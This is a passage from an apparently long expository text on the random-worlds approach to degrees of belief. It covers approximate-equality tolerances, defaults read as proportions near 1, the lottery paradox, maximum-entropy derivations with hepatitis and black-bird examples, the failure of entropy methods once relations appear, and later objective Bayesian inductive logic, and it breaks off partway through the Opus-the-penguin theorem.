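The statements about penguins used ≈₁ and ≈₂ because one statistic can be much more accurate than another, for example if one comes from ten thousand hospital records and the other from fifty. The language therefore has an unlimited supply of signs ≈₁, ≈₂, ≈₃, ..., each with its own tolerance. The choice of subscript is arbitrary, but using the same one twice implies that the two tolerances are equal. Grove and colleagues advise using a new subscript for each comparison unless one knows that the tolerances are the same.

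Using one tolerance for all the proportions or a separate one for each often makes no difference. *Generating New Beliefs From Old* (Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, 2013) uses a single sign ≈ throughout. In its example, a birdwatcher knows that about 70% of red birds and about 10% of other birds are cardinals. If the birdwatcher is sure that a bird is red, the degree of belief that it is a cardinal is 0.7, whether the two proportions share a tolerance or have separate ones.

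### When there is no degree of belief

In other cases the result depends on which tolerance is larger. Let P be some property, and take this example from Grove and colleagues:

(‖P(x)‖ₓ ≈₁ 0.3 or ‖P(x)‖ₓ ≈₂ 0.4) and not ‖P(x)‖ₓ ≈₃ 0.4.

The share of individuals with the property is about 30% or about 40%, and it is not about 40%. With exact equality, the answer would obviously be 0.3. With tolerances, there are two cases:

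- If τ₂ is no larger than τ₃, the last clause excludes everything that "≈₂ 0.4" allows. The share must be near 0.3, and the degree of belief that a given individual has the property tends to 0.3 + τ₁.
- If τ₂ is larger than τ₃, some shares near 0.4 remain possible. With τ₂ = 0.02 and τ₃ = 0.01, for example, a share of 0.415 is close enough to 0.4 for ≈₂ and too far from it for ≈₃. Shares near 0.4 have far more arrangements than shares near 0.3, so they dominate, and the degree of belief tends to 0.4 + τ₂.

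As the tolerances shrink, the result approaches 0.3 if τ₃ is always twice τ₂, and 0.4 if τ₂ is always twice τ₃. Because this limit depends on how the tolerances go to zero, the method assigns no degree of belief. Grove and colleagues call such a case *not robust*.

Grove and colleagues argue that this is not merely an artefact of the subscripts. A single sign ≈ would give 0.3, but they consider that answer less reasonable than it looks. If the 0.4 in the first clause is changed to 0.399, then once the tolerances are small enough, a share of 0.399 no longer counts as "about 0.4", so the last clause excludes nothing relevant and the degree of belief is 0.399. Changing one figure by 0.001 would therefore move the degree of belief from 0.3 to 0.399. They do not think that anyone should act on a number that depends so heavily on tiny differences in measurement. If the agent knows that the two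 0.4s are the same quantity, using the same subscript for both expresses this and gives 0.3.

I find this defence persuasive only in part.

The random-worlds answer also changes abruptly, from 0.399 to no answer. The advantage is that the agent can tell from a missing answer that the figures are too imprecise to settle the question, which a definite answer of 0.3 would not reveal.

Grove and colleagues mention that they could have defined the degree of belief as an interval, running from the limit of the lower limits to the limit of the upper limits, and that most of their results would hardly change. An interval helps when the fraction keeps swinging as N grows, but it does not help here, because both ends would tend to 0.3 or to 0.4 depending on the tolerances. Covering such cases would require reporting the whole range of values that different ways of shrinking the tolerances can produce.

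The negated statistic causes the trouble in this example. Grove and colleagues considered banning negations, since it is hard to think of a case in which all we know about a proportion is that it is "not even approximately" some number. They kept them because they needed them to rewrite complicated statements in a simple standard form, but defined a condition, *essential positivity*, that rules out harmful ones. The test for it sets all tolerances to zero and replaces each strict inequality with its weak version. In the example, "the share is below 0.4 or above 0.4" becomes "at most 0.4 or at least 0.4", which excludes nothing. A share of 0.4 is then allowed and replaces 0.3 as the share with the most arrangements, so the knowledge base fails the test. If weakening the inequalities does not change which shares have the most arrangements, small tolerances cannot cause a sudden jump of this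 kind.

Non-robust cases can also arise without a negated statistic. Suppose the share is at most about 0.3 or at least about 0.7. Because these values are equally far from one half, the degree of belief tends to 0.3 if the first tolerance is even slightly larger, to 0.7 if the second is, and to 0.5 if they are equal. Replacing 0.7 with 0.6 makes the degree of belief 0.6, whichever tolerance is larger.

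In another example, we know that either about 30% of individuals have the property and c is one of them, or about 30% have it and c is not. The degree of belief that c has the property can tend to 1, 0 or 0.3, depending on the tolerances in the two alternatives. If the first tolerance is larger, almost all the worlds that fit this information have a proportion slightly too high for the second alternative, so c has the property in nearly all of them. This is not a counterexample to direct inference, because the theorem does not apply when the information about c cannot be separated from the statistics.

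The statement whose probability we want can also contain a tolerance. If the agent knows that ‖P(x)‖ₓ ≈₁ 0.3, the degree of belief that ‖P(x)‖ₓ ≈₂ 0.3 tends to 0 or 1 depending on which tolerance is larger. Koller and Halpern (1992), in *A Logic for Approximate Reasoning*, offer an alternative that ties the tolerances in a question more closely to those in the knowledge base.

### Defaults as proportions near 1

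Approximate equality can also express defaults, which are rules of thumb that allow exceptions. For example, "Birds typically fly" becomes ‖Fly(x)|Bird(x)‖ₓ ≈₁ 1, meaning that almost all birds fly. An exact 1 would leave no room for exceptions, but with a tolerance of 0.001, a population of a million birds can include a thousand that do not fly. Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1993), in *Statistical Foundations for Default Reasoning*, describe defaults as "extreme statistical statements". A *default conclusion* is a statement whose degree of belief is 1.

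Reading "typically" as "≈ 1" lets us combine conclusions. The proportion of exceptions to several defaults together is at most the sum of the proportions for each, and this sum goes to zero as the tolerances do. Reading "typically" as "more than half" would be simpler, but if 60% of birds fly and 60% sing, as few as 20% might do both. A higher fixed threshold has the same problem when we combine more properties, since five properties that each hold for 90% of birds might hold together for only half of them.

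In 1975, the philosopher Ernest Adams interpreted defaults as probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, and Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl developed this into a system called ε-semantics. Its language can describe whole propositions but not proportions of a population, so it does not separate the statistic about birds from the belief about Tweety. The random-worlds method treats the default as a statistic and derives the conclusion about Tweety from it by direct inference.

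Bacchus and colleagues prove that default conclusions obey the rules that researchers on default reasoning generally regard as basic:

- *Reflexivity*: the knowledge base is one of its own conclusions.
- *Left Logical Equivalence*: logically equivalent knowledge bases lead to the same conclusions.
- *Right Weakening*: anything that follows logically from a conclusion is also a conclusion.
- *And*: if two statements are conclusions, so is their conjunction.
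- *Or*: a conclusion that follows from each of two knowledge bases also follows when the agent knows only that one or the other is true.
- *Cut* and *Cautious Monotonicity*: adding a conclusion to the knowledge base neither creates new conclusions nor removes old ones.

Cut and Cautious Monotonicity follow from a more general fact. If the degree of belief in θ is 1, adding θ to the knowledge base leaves the degree of belief in φ unchanged, whatever its value, including Eric's 0.8. At any given N and tolerance, the probability of φ is an average of its probabilities in the worlds where θ is true and those where θ is false, weighted by the share of each kind of world. The share of worlds where θ is false tends to zero, so in the limit only the worlds where θ is true affect the average.

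David Poole's example of a broken arm shows why *Or* matters. Arms are typically usable, but broken arms typically are not. Eric has a broken arm, but we don't know which one. In Raymond Reiter's default logic, a well-known rival system, we would conclude that both of Eric's arms are usable. In the random-worlds method, we conclude that at least one arm is unusable if the left arm is broken, and likewise if the right arm is broken, so by *Or* at least one arm is unusable. Similar reasoning shows that at least one arm is usable. By *And*, exactly one arm is usable, but we can't conclude which.

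A stronger rule, *Rational Monotonicity*, says that a conclusion φ should still hold after any θ is added to the knowledge base, unless the knowledge base already led to "not θ". The random-worlds method obeys this rule whenever the new degree of belief in φ exists, which it always does if there was a degree of belief in θ beforehand. The rule holds because the probability of "not φ" after learning θ is at most its probability before, divided by the probability of θ, and the numerator tends to zero while the denominator does not.

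Defaults can also contain other defaults. "People who normally go to bed late normally rise late" involves three approximate statistics: the proportion of days on which a person goes to bed late, the proportion of days on which that person rises late, and the proportion of people who normally rise late among those who normally go to bed late. If Alice normally goes to bed late, direct inference gives a degree of belief of 1 that she normally rises late. We can then add this conclusion to the knowledge base, and a second direct inference gives the same degree of belief that she will rise late tomorrow. The statement that Alice normally goes to bed late must use the same sign, ≈₂, as the general rule, so that she belongs to the class the rule describes.

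Elsewhere, sharing a tolerance can lead to odd conclusions. Geffner found one in a system that Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl had built on ε-semantics and maximum entropy, with a single tolerance for all defaults. His example used abstract letters, but it can be restated in terms of taxes. Suppose students with jobs typically pay tax, and residents of a certain tax haven typically do not. Nothing follows about whether a student with a job who lives in the haven pays tax. If we add that students in general typically do not pay tax, the system implies that this student does pay, although the new rule, if anything, counts against that conclusion.

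This happens because the classes differ in size. If almost no students pay tax but almost all students with jobs do, then students with jobs must be a tiny minority of students. Exceptions to their rule are a tiny share of a tiny class, while exceptions to the haven's rule are a tiny share of a class of ordinary size. This leaves much more room for exceptions to the haven's rule, so in most worlds a student who falls under both rules is an exception to the haven's rule. With separate tolerances, the haven's rule can be strict enough to reverse the result. If the agent doesn't know which rule is stricter, the method assigns no degree of belief, just as when defaults about Quakers and Republicans conflict over whether Richard Nixon is a pacifist.

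### The lottery

Kyburg's lottery paradox is a good test for any theory of defaults. In a large lottery with one winner, it seems reasonable to conclude of each ticket holder that he or she will not win. Together, these conclusions imply that nobody will win, which is false.

Suppose the knowledge base states that there is exactly one winner, that the winner has a ticket, and that Carol has a ticket. If there are known to be a million ticket holders, the degree of belief that Carol wins is one in a million. If the number of ticket holders is unknown, we count worlds. With n individuals, t of them ticket holders, there are t possible winners and t individuals who might be Carol. That makes t² combinations, and Carol wins in t of them. Summed over every possible set of ticket holders, she wins in n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the n(n + 1) × 2ⁿ⁻² combinations. The degree of belief that she wins is therefore 2/(n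 + 1), or 0.002 for 999 individuals. It tends to 0 as n grows, so "Carol will not win" is a default conclusion. The degree of belief that someone wins is 1 for every n, because the knowledge base implies it.

This does not conflict with the *And* rule, which covers any fixed number of conclusions. If the agent knows ten ticket holders by name, the degree of belief that none of them wins is also 1. "Nobody wins" would require one conclusion for each ticket holder, and the number of ticket holders grows with n.

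An agent who knows only that ticket holders typically do not win should not conclude that nobody wins. Suppose 1,000 people hold tickets and at most 1% of them can win. There is one way for nobody to win, 1,000 ways for one person to win and 499,500 ways for two people to win, and the count keeps rising up to ten winners. The degree of belief that somebody wins therefore tends to 1. Similarly, "birds typically fly" leads to a degree of belief of 1 that some bird does not fly. This fits the idea that defaults have exceptions, but the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz, who compiled a list of test problems for default reasoning, wanted the universal conclusion, here that all birds fly.

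Poole's version of the paradox concerns species rather than individuals. Every bird belongs to one of a finite list of species, and each species is exceptional in some way. For instance, birds typically fly, but penguins don't. On the random-worlds reading, a species that departs from a default about birds must be a negligible share of all birds. With ten such species, the shares must add up to 1 while each tends to zero, so no world fits the knowledge base once the tolerances are small enough. Bacchus and colleagues regard this inconsistency as an advantage, since it alerts the user that the defaults cannot all be true.

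The drawback is that "typically" becomes very strict, so penguins and the other flightless birds together must be a vanishing share of birds. One could lower the threshold from nearly 1 to some fixed proportion, but then the *And* rule would fail. Koller and Halpern's logic is a compromise. In it, "almost all" means arbitrarily close to 1 whenever the knowledge base allows it, and otherwise within τ of 1, with τ just large enough to make the knowledge base consistent.

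## How does maximum entropy supply the proportions that are not known?

Direct inference needs a proportion, and the knowledge base may not contain one. A doctor may know only that at most 30% of patients have some condition, or a birdwatcher may have a figure for birds and want one for animals in general. The random-worlds method still gives a degree of belief, because one can count worlds without knowing the proportion. Grove and colleagues showed that when the knowledge base contains only names and one-place predicates, such as "x has jaundice", almost all the worlds have nearly the same proportions, which are the most evenly spread ones that the agent's knowledge allows. Direct inference can use these in place of the missing proportion.

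### Atoms and entropy

An atom describes an individual by affirming or denying every one-place predicate in the language. With k predicates there are 2ᵏ atoms. Hep and Jaun, for example, give four: both conditions, hepatitis only, jaundice only, and neither. Each individual satisfies exactly one atom, so assigning individuals to atoms determines which properties each one has. A world consists of this assignment and a choice of which individual each name denotes.

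A knowledge base of this kind does little more than restrict the shares of the atoms. For example, "80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis" means that the "both" atom is four times as large as the "jaundice only" atom. Grove and colleagues prove that one can rewrite every sentence of the language, however deeply it nests quantifiers and proportions, as a combination of statements about the shares of the atoms, whether an atom is empty, and which atom a named individual falls under. The rewritten sentence is typically exponentially longer.

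Entropy measures how evenly the individuals are spread over the atoms. If the K atoms have shares u₁, ..., u_K, the entropy is

H(u) = −(u₁ ln u₁ + ... + u_K ln u_K),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0 ln 0 counts as 0. If everyone falls under the same atom, the entropy is 0. If all atoms have equal shares, it reaches its maximum, ln K. With a single predicate and hence two atoms, shares of 0.5 and 0.5 have entropy 0.693, shares of 0.3 and 0.7 have 0.611, and shares of 0.1 and 0.9 have 0.325.

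### Why nearly all worlds have high entropy

Take one predicate, P, and N individuals. There are N!/(r!(N − r)!) ways to choose the r individuals that have P. Stirling's approximation puts m! at about mᵐe⁻ᵐ, leaving out a factor that grows only like the square root of m. When we substitute this for the three factorials, the powers of e cancel and leave

Nᴺ / (rʳ (N − r)ᴺ⁻ʳ).

If u is the share r/N, the expression becomes (1/u) to the power uN, times (1/(1 − u)) to the power (1 − u)N. Its natural logarithm is N × (−u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u)), which is N times the entropy H(u). The number of worlds with share u is therefore roughly e to the power N × H(u).

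Because N multiplies the entropy in the exponent, a small difference in entropy makes an enormous difference in the number of ways a share can arise. Shares of 0.3 and 0.2 have entropies of 0.611 and 0.500. Among 100 individuals, there are about 55,000 times as many ways for 30 to have the property as for 20 to have it. Among 1,000 individuals, there are about 10⁴⁸ times as many ways for 300 to have it as for 200.

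The same calculation works for any number of atoms. If N₁, ..., N_K individuals fall under the K atoms, there are N!/(N₁! × ... × N_K!) ways to sort them, which is again roughly e to the power N × H(u). Each name multiplies the count by at most N, and the factors that Stirling's approximation leaves out are also powers of N, which an exponential outgrows. Relations that the knowledge base doesn't mention multiply every count by the same number, which cancels.

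Grove and colleagues conclude that one can ignore all worlds except those whose shares are close to the maximum-entropy shares, however narrowly one defines "close". The count above makes this plausible, but the proof is difficult and uses algebraic geometry. One has to show that large worlds can approach every combination of shares that the constraints allow.

Physicists have used this concentration of possibilities since the nineteenth century, and one of them, Edwin Jaynes, named it. In physics the "individuals" are particles and the logical atoms correspond to, for instance, quantum states. The logarithm of the number of arrangements is the Boltzmann entropy, which *Description Complexity of Unary Structures in First-Order Logic with Links to Entropy* (2024) applies to logical structures with one-place predicates. There, structures with very high entropy need much longer formulas to describe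 them than structures with very low entropy. Statistical mechanics is rarely about one particular particle, but the doctor's question is about Eric, so Grove and colleagues needed direct inference to get from the population to a named individual.

### From the most even proportions to one individual

The maximum-entropy procedure is easiest to follow for a property P that at most about 30% of individuals have. The knowledge base is ‖P(x)‖ₓ ≼₁ 0.3, and the question is whether c has P.

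The first step is to find the share with the highest entropy. The constraint allows any share up to 0.3 + τ₁. Entropy rises as the share goes from 0 to one half, so the maximum is at 0.3 + τ₁.

For any small margin ε, this share is within ε of 0.3 + τ₁ in almost all the worlds, so the degree of belief that it lies in that range is 1. By the rules for default conclusions, adding a statement with degree of belief 1 to the knowledge base changes no other degree of belief. The agent can therefore add the range to the knowledge base and treat the share as known to within ε.

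The direct inference theorem, applied to the enlarged knowledge base, then implies that the degree of belief that c has P lies within ε of 0.3 + τ₁. Since this holds for every ε, the degree of belief equals 0.3 + τ₁, and it tends to 0.3 as the tolerance goes to zero.

By the same steps, if the agent knows only that the share of a property lies in some interval, and nothing else in the knowledge base affects the property, the degree of belief is the endpoint closest to one half, or one half itself if the interval contains it. "At least 60%" gives 0.6, and "between 40% and 70%" gives 0.5. The effect is weaker in small populations. In the five-patient ward where between 3/5 and 4/5 of patients have hepatitis, the degree of belief was 2/3. With 100 patients and the same range it is about 0.614, and it tends to 0.6 as the population grows.

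This tendency toward one half is hard to defend as a claim about populations. For someone who knows nothing about a property, a degree of belief of 0.5 that a given individual has it seems reasonable. But random worlds also assigns degree of belief 1 to the claim that between 49% and 51% of all individuals have it. With 10,000 individuals, more than 95% of the worlds already satisfy this claim. Bacchus and colleagues raise the problem themselves, noting that before anyone has looked at any birds, there is no obvious reason to expect half of them to fly rather than a third.

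### Hepatitis over eight atoms

The doctor's example shows how the procedure handles several properties at once. Suppose the doctor knows that all patients with hepatitis have jaundice, that about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, that about 25% of patients have blue eyes, and that Eric has jaundice. The three predicates give eight atoms, but the two that combine hepatitis with no jaundice are empty, so six remain.

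The knowledge base does not fix the share of patients with jaundice. Call it j. The shares of patients with both conditions, with jaundice only and with neither are then 0.8j, 0.2j and 1 − j. Write h(u) for the entropy of the two shares u and 1 − u. The entropy of the three medical groups is

h(j) + j × h(0.8).

The first term measures how evenly jaundice divides the patients, and the second measures how evenly hepatitis divides the jaundiced ones. Since h(0.8) is about 0.5, the maximum is where ln((1 − j)/j) + 0.5 = 0, so j/(1 − j) is about 1.65 and j is about 0.623.

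Eye color adds the most entropy when it is independent of the medical facts, that is, when a quarter of each medical group has blue eyes. The maximum-entropy shares are therefore:

| | Blue eyes | Other eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis and jaundice | 0.125 | 0.374 |
| Jaundice only | 0.031 | 0.093 |
| Neither | 0.094 | 0.283 |

Eric has jaundice, so only the first two rows matter, and together they contain 0.623 of all patients. In these rows, patients with hepatitis make up 0.498 of all patients, so the proportion of jaundiced patients with hepatitis is 0.498/0.623 = 0.8. Those with blue eyes make up 0.125 + 0.031 = 0.156 of all patients, or 0.25 of those with jaundice. Those with both make up 0.125 of all patients, or 0.2 of those with jaundice, which is the product of 0.8 and 0.25.

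The 0.8 follows from the direct inference theorem without any use of entropy. The theorem as Grove and colleagues state it isn't quite enough to give the 0.25, though they say it is. The doctor has a figure for blue eyes among all patients, but Eric is known to be jaundiced, so one also needs the share of blue eyes among jaundiced patients. The maximum-entropy calculation supplies that share.

The method also assigns degree of belief 1 to the claim that about 62% of patients have jaundice, a figure in the table that the doctor was not given. Its degree of belief that Tom, a patient about whom the doctor knows nothing, has jaundice is 0.62. The figure is above one half because patients with jaundice may or may not have hepatitis, while patients without jaundice cannot have it. This doesn't affect the answer about Eric's hepatitis, which depends on the ratio within the jaundiced group. But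 it shows that the figures maximum entropy supplies can depend on which predicates the language contains.

### Black birds

Maximum entropy does not always make properties independent in the absence of evidence to the contrary, though people sometimes say it does. Bacchus and colleagues give a counterexample in which about 20% of birds are black and about 10% of animals are birds. The problem is to determine how strongly one should believe that Clyde, an arbitrary animal, is black.

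In the knowledge base, 10% of animals are birds and 20% of birds are black. The knowledge base does not specify the color of the other animals, which make up 90% of the total, so maximum entropy divides them evenly into 45% black and 45% not. Black birds add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, so 47% of all animals are black, and the degree of belief that Clyde is black is 0.47. It would be 0.2 if being black were independent of being a bird, which the knowledge base permits but maximum entropy does not assume.

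If 10 of 100 animals are birds and two of the birds are black, there are about 27 million times as many ways for 45 of the other 90 animals to be black as for 18 to be. Being black is independent of being a bird only when 18 of the others are black, and that is true in almost none of the worlds.

In the hospital example, by contrast, eye color was independent of illness because the doctor had a figure for eye color among all patients. Any dependence between the two would have lowered the entropy without bringing either property's overall share closer to one half. The figure for black birds covers only birds, so maximum entropy sets the share of black animals among the rest at one half. Color would be independent of being a bird if the agent knew the overall share of black animals and had no separate figure for birds.

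The value 0.47 seems a poor guide to real animals. Most people who learned that a fifth of birds are black would expect the proportion among other animals to be closer to a fifth than a half. The random-worlds method does not support this kind of inference from one class to another.

### When the calculation works

In these examples, one could set the tolerances to zero and read the answer off a single set of shares. Grove and colleagues prove a general theorem about when this works (Theorem 4.11). It concerns cases where the agent knows that c belongs to a class ψ, nothing else in the knowledge base mentions c, and both ψ and the property φ are simple combinations of one-place predicates. The degree of belief that c has φ is then the share of individuals in ψ that have φ, computed from the maximum-entropy shares with all tolerances set to zero. The theorem has three conditions.

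The first is that only one set of shares has maximum entropy. This always holds when the constraints are linear, as they are for ordinary percentages joined by "and". If two sets tied, their average would also satisfy the constraints and would have higher entropy. Constraints joined by "or" can produce ties, for example when a share must be at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. Constraints on products of proportions can also produce them.

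The knowledge base must also be essentially positive. This condition, introduced with the example of the share that is about 0.3 or 0.4 but not about 0.4, keeps negated proportions from causing a jump when the tolerances reach zero.

The last condition requires the class ψ to have a positive share at the maximum, to avoid division by zero, but typical sets of defaults violate it. Suppose that birds typically fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins typically don't fly. Like the students with jobs, penguins must then be a vanishing share of the larger class, and their share is zero when the tolerances are zero. The same is true of any class that is an exception to a default about a larger class, and default reasoning is largely about such classes.

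Looking more closely at the shares does not solve this problem, because two knowledge bases can have the same shares and still lead to different degrees of belief. Suppose one agent knows that penguins are rare and that they rarely fly, and another knows only that they are rare. The first agent's degree of belief that the penguin Tweety flies is 0, as before, and the second's is 0.5. But the maximum-entropy shares at zero tolerance are the same for both agents, with no penguins and the other animals divided evenly into fliers and non-fliers.

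The two agents still differ before the tolerances reach zero. For the first agent, penguins have a share of τ₁ at maximum entropy and flying penguins a share of τ₁ × τ₂, so the share of penguins that fly is τ₂, which tends to 0. For the second agent, half of penguins fly at every tolerance. Calculating with nonzero tolerances is hard in general, but Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl had found algorithms for it in their default system. Grove and colleagues prove that a rule follows in that system exactly when random worlds gives it a degree of belief of 1 with the same tolerance for all defaults. The algorithms therefore also apply to random worlds in that case, as does the odd conclusion about working students in a tax haven.

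Another theorem extends the calculation to questions about several individuals, including questions that involve relations, provided the knowledge base itself has only one-place predicates. Under the theorem, different names count as independent draws from the maximum-entropy shares. If Eric and Tom both have jaundice, the degree of belief that both have hepatitis is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The exact figure for two patients from a group of ten with eight cases was 28/45, or about 0.62, and the difference between the two figures approaches zero as the group grows.

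### Maximum entropy applied to propositions

Most people who use maximum entropy assign probabilities directly to propositions such as "it is a bird" and "it flies", without mentioning individuals or worlds. In 1986 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a logic that takes some of these probabilities as given and finds the range they allow for others. The range is often too wide to be useful. If the probability of flying given that something is a bird is at least 0.7, and the probability that it is yellow is at most 0.2, then the probability that a yellow bird flies can be anything from 0 to 1, because yellow birds could be a small group of exceptions. Nilsson therefore suggested choosing the distribution with maximum entropy, which makes being yellow independent of the other propositions and gives a yellow bird a 0.7 probability of flying.

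The usual argument for this choice, due to Jaynes, is that the maximum-entropy distribution adds the least information to what one already knows. A different argument comes from counting worlds. Each proposition becomes a one-place predicate, so that "it flies" becomes Fly(x), and each stated probability becomes an approximate proportion. Each way of making the propositions true or false then corresponds to an atom. According to another theorem of Grove and colleagues (Theorem 4.14), if β′ has positive probability, the maximum-entropy probability of β given β′ equals the random-worlds degree of belief that c has the property β when the agent knows that c has β′.

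The logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská had already proved a result of this kind in 1989, as had Lokendra Shastri. Paris and Vencovská used knowledge bases without names and allowed only statements that a proportion, or a proportion within a class, is approximately some number. They too recognized that such a theory needs a formal notion of approximation. The later theorem about the maximum-entropy shares covers much more, including the nonlinear constraint that two properties are approximately independent.

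Anyone who accepts equal weights for worlds therefore has a reason to accept maximum entropy over properties. Objections to maximum entropy, such as its dependence on the choice of language and its trouble with causal information, also become objections to random worlds.

### Why relations break the connection

The connection to entropy seems to fail once the knowledge base mentions a two-place predicate. Suppose a doctor knows only that a patient has to be infected to infect anyone. The language has Infected(x) and Infects(x, y). In a ward of N patients, an uninfected patient has infected nobody, which is one possibility. An infected patient may have infected any subset of the N patients (the logic allows self-infection), which gives 2ᴺ possibilities. The degree of belief that Eric is infected is therefore 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ + 1). For five patients it is 32/33, about 0.97, and it tends to 1 as N grows.

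Maximum entropy over the two atoms "infected" and "not infected" would give 0.5, but random worlds gives 1. Maximum entropy fails here because N individuals can be sorted into K atoms in at most Kᴺ ways, while a relation involves N² separate yes-or-no choices. Any effect the relation has on the count therefore outweighs the entropy. The answer of 1 is also a problem for random worlds itself, since the doctor has learned nothing that bears on whether Eric is ill. The direct inference theorem still applies, however, so if the doctor adds that about 5% of patients are infected, the degree of belief is 0.05.

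Grove and colleagues doubt that the atoms can be replaced with richer descriptions that include relations. A language with one two-place predicate R can describe any network of points and connections. The number of neighbors a point has is one of its properties, so there are infinitely many properties instead of 2ᵏ. In almost all large networks, no two points share all their properties, so there are no groups of points with the same properties whose proportions could be counted. The knowledge base can't be rewritten in terms of proportions either, because in a sentence such as "for every y there is an x such that R(x, y)", one quantifier depends on the other and the two cannot be separated. Grove and colleagues offer their view as a conjecture, because it isn't clear how to even state a theorem that no version of entropy can work.

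Relations can also prevent the degree of belief from existing. Suppose the patients stand in a queue, described by a two-place predicate for "x is ahead of y", and every second patient has a red bracelet, starting with the first. The last patient then has a red bracelet in every world if the number of patients is odd, and in no world if it is even. As the number of patients grows, the fraction of worlds in which the last patient has one alternates between 0 and 1. It therefore has no limit, even though the knowledge base contains no statistics or tolerances.

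*Asymptotic conditional probabilities* (1996), by Grove, Halpern and Koller, covers the case with relations. It credits M. I. Liogon'kii with the basic discovery about such limits, and Ronald Fagin had found similar failures in 1976. Grove and colleagues went further and proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether the limit exists, and that almost every other question about it is also undecidable. These results hold even when the language has no proportions or equality and quantifiers are nested only two deep. With only one-place predicates and no statistics, however, the limit always exists and can be computed if the knowledge base is true in arbitrarily large worlds.

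The proof uses knowledge bases that force every world to imitate the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Bacchus and colleagues reply that ordinary knowledge bases don't do this, and that most statistical work concerns properties of one unit at a time, such as a patient's symptoms and diseases. They also proved some results by rearranging worlds instead of using entropy, and these hold for relations too. One result is that two bodies of knowledge whose vocabularies share only a name yield independent conclusions about that name. If the doctor also knows that 40% of hospital patients are over 60, the degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis and is over 60 is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

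### Later work on entropy in first-order logic

Later researchers have sought inductive logics that handle richer languages. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows a limit on what they can achieve. A probability function on the sentences of arithmetic cannot be defined in arithmetic, much less computed, if the probabilities for individual numbers fix the probability of "some number has the property". The result concerns an infinite domain, so it does not apply directly to counts of finite worlds. It holds whether or not a system includes direct inference.

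The most developed system is objective Bayesian inductive logic, which Williamson surveys in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2023). Its language allows relations and has infinitely many names, t₁, t₂ and so on, one for each individual. For each n, one computes the entropy of a probability function over all complete descriptions of the first n individuals. One function has greater entropy than another if its entropy is higher for every n from some point on. Rational degrees of belief are given by a permitted function that no other permitted function has greater entropy than in this sense.

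This logic takes direct inference as a premise. Williamson's "evidential norm" requires degrees of belief to match known empirical probabilities, so a person who knows that a deck of cards is complete must believe to degree 0.25 that the next card is a club. Entropy only fills in what the evidence leaves open, though the results can closely resemble those of random worlds. If the evidence puts the probability that the next individual has a property between 0.7 and 0.8, the logic gives 0.7, again the end nearest one half. The language cannot express proportions, so before using the logic the agent has to decide which probability a statistic supports for which individual, and this includes dealing with the reference class problem.

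Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2022), in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic*, worked out when the maximum is unique. In one example, an agent believes to degree 0.7 that everything has the property U. The remaining 0.3 is spread evenly over all the descriptions, in half of which t₁ has U, so the degree of belief that t₁ has U is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. Unlike random worlds, the logic also has a large class of inferences with relations for which an algorithm always finds the answer. The method is to ignore statements that have probability 0 when all descriptions are equally likely. For instance, "Eric has hepatitis or everybody has blue eyes" reduces to "Eric has hepatitis", since the probability that everybody in an infinite population has blue eyes is 0. The doctor's law that all hepatitis patients have jaundice also has probability 0 by this measure,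 so a knowledge base that asserts it falls outside the class.

*Probabilities of the Third Type* (Weitkämper 2022) approaches the question from machine learning. Its networks let the probability of a fact depend continuously on a relative frequency, as when a person's chance of catching a disease depends on the share of people who have it. Weitkämper describes the distributions that these networks approach as the population grows, which matters if one trains a model on a small population and uses it on a large one. Direct inference holds only if the modeler sets the probability equal to the frequency, and the networks allow any other continuous function as well.

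Owen Barnett and Jeff Paris proposed a system closer to random worlds in 2008. They restrict the premises to n individuals, maximize entropy there, and let n grow. If the premises are certain, the distribution with maximum entropy gives equal probability to every description that fits them, which amounts to counting worlds in which every individual has a name. Direct inference from an exact proportion would then hold because, as in Carnap's languages, exchanging two individuals does not change the weights. Like the random-worlds limit, the entropy limit does not always exist. Williamson conjectured that where it exists and satisfies the premises, it agrees with objective Bayesian inductive logic. Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson confirmed this for several kinds of premise, including universal laws such as the doctor's, in *Towards the entropy-limit conjecture* (2020), but the general question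 is open.

Another line of work attaches probabilities to rules with variables, such as "if x is an elephant and y is a zookeeper, x likes y with probability 0.9". Landes and Williamson (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Applied to Inductive Logic and Reasoning*, an introduction to a collection of papers, list one on such rules by Christoph Beierle, Marc Finthammer and Gabriele Kern-Isberner. On one reading, the rule gives each pair a probability of 0.9, so it directly asserts what direct inference would conclude, and a known exception such as Fred must be excluded from the rule. On another, the probabilities need only average 0.9 over all the pairs, weighted by how likely each is to be an elephant and a zookeeper. This is a linear constraint, so there is a single distribution with maximum entropy. If the knowledge base treats all individuals alike, that distribution must do so too, and every pair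 again gets 0.9. If there are exceptions, the average can stay at 0.9 while the other pairs rise above it, as in a population where the proportion includes the exceptions.

Jaeger's *A Logic for Inductive Probabilistic Reasoning* puts proportions and degrees of belief in one language, as random worlds does, but connects them by a separate principle. The agent's beliefs about an individual should be as close as possible to the population's statistics, given what the agent believes about that individual. The closest distribution is the one with the smallest cross-entropy, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. If 70% of As are Bs and the agent is sure that a is an A, the closest distribution is the one among the As, so the degree of belief that a is a B is 0.7. If the agent is only 90% sure that a is an A, and 20% of non-As are Bs, the degree of belief is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1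 × 0.2 = 0.65. Direct inference is the special case in which the agent is certain which class the individual belongs to.

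## Which facts about the individual can be ignored, and which class counts?

The direct inference theorem requires a statistic for exactly the class defined by everything the agent knows about the individual, and such a statistic is rarely available. A doctor who finds Eric's height in his hospital records would ignore it and keep 0.8 as the degree of belief. The random-worlds method must justify ignoring his height without also justifying ignoring his jaundice.

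### Opus the penguin

Bacchus and colleagues give a reason that covers many cases in a second theorem (Theorem 5.16). In their example, an agent knows that about 90% of penguins swim, as do about 1% of sparrows, 5% of birds, 30% of animals and nearly 100% of fish. Opus is a black penguin with a large nose. The agent has no statistic for black penguins with large noses, but the degree of belief that Opus swims is 0.9.

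The theorem concerns a property (swimming) and a class whose figure the agent wants to use (penguins). It has four conditions:

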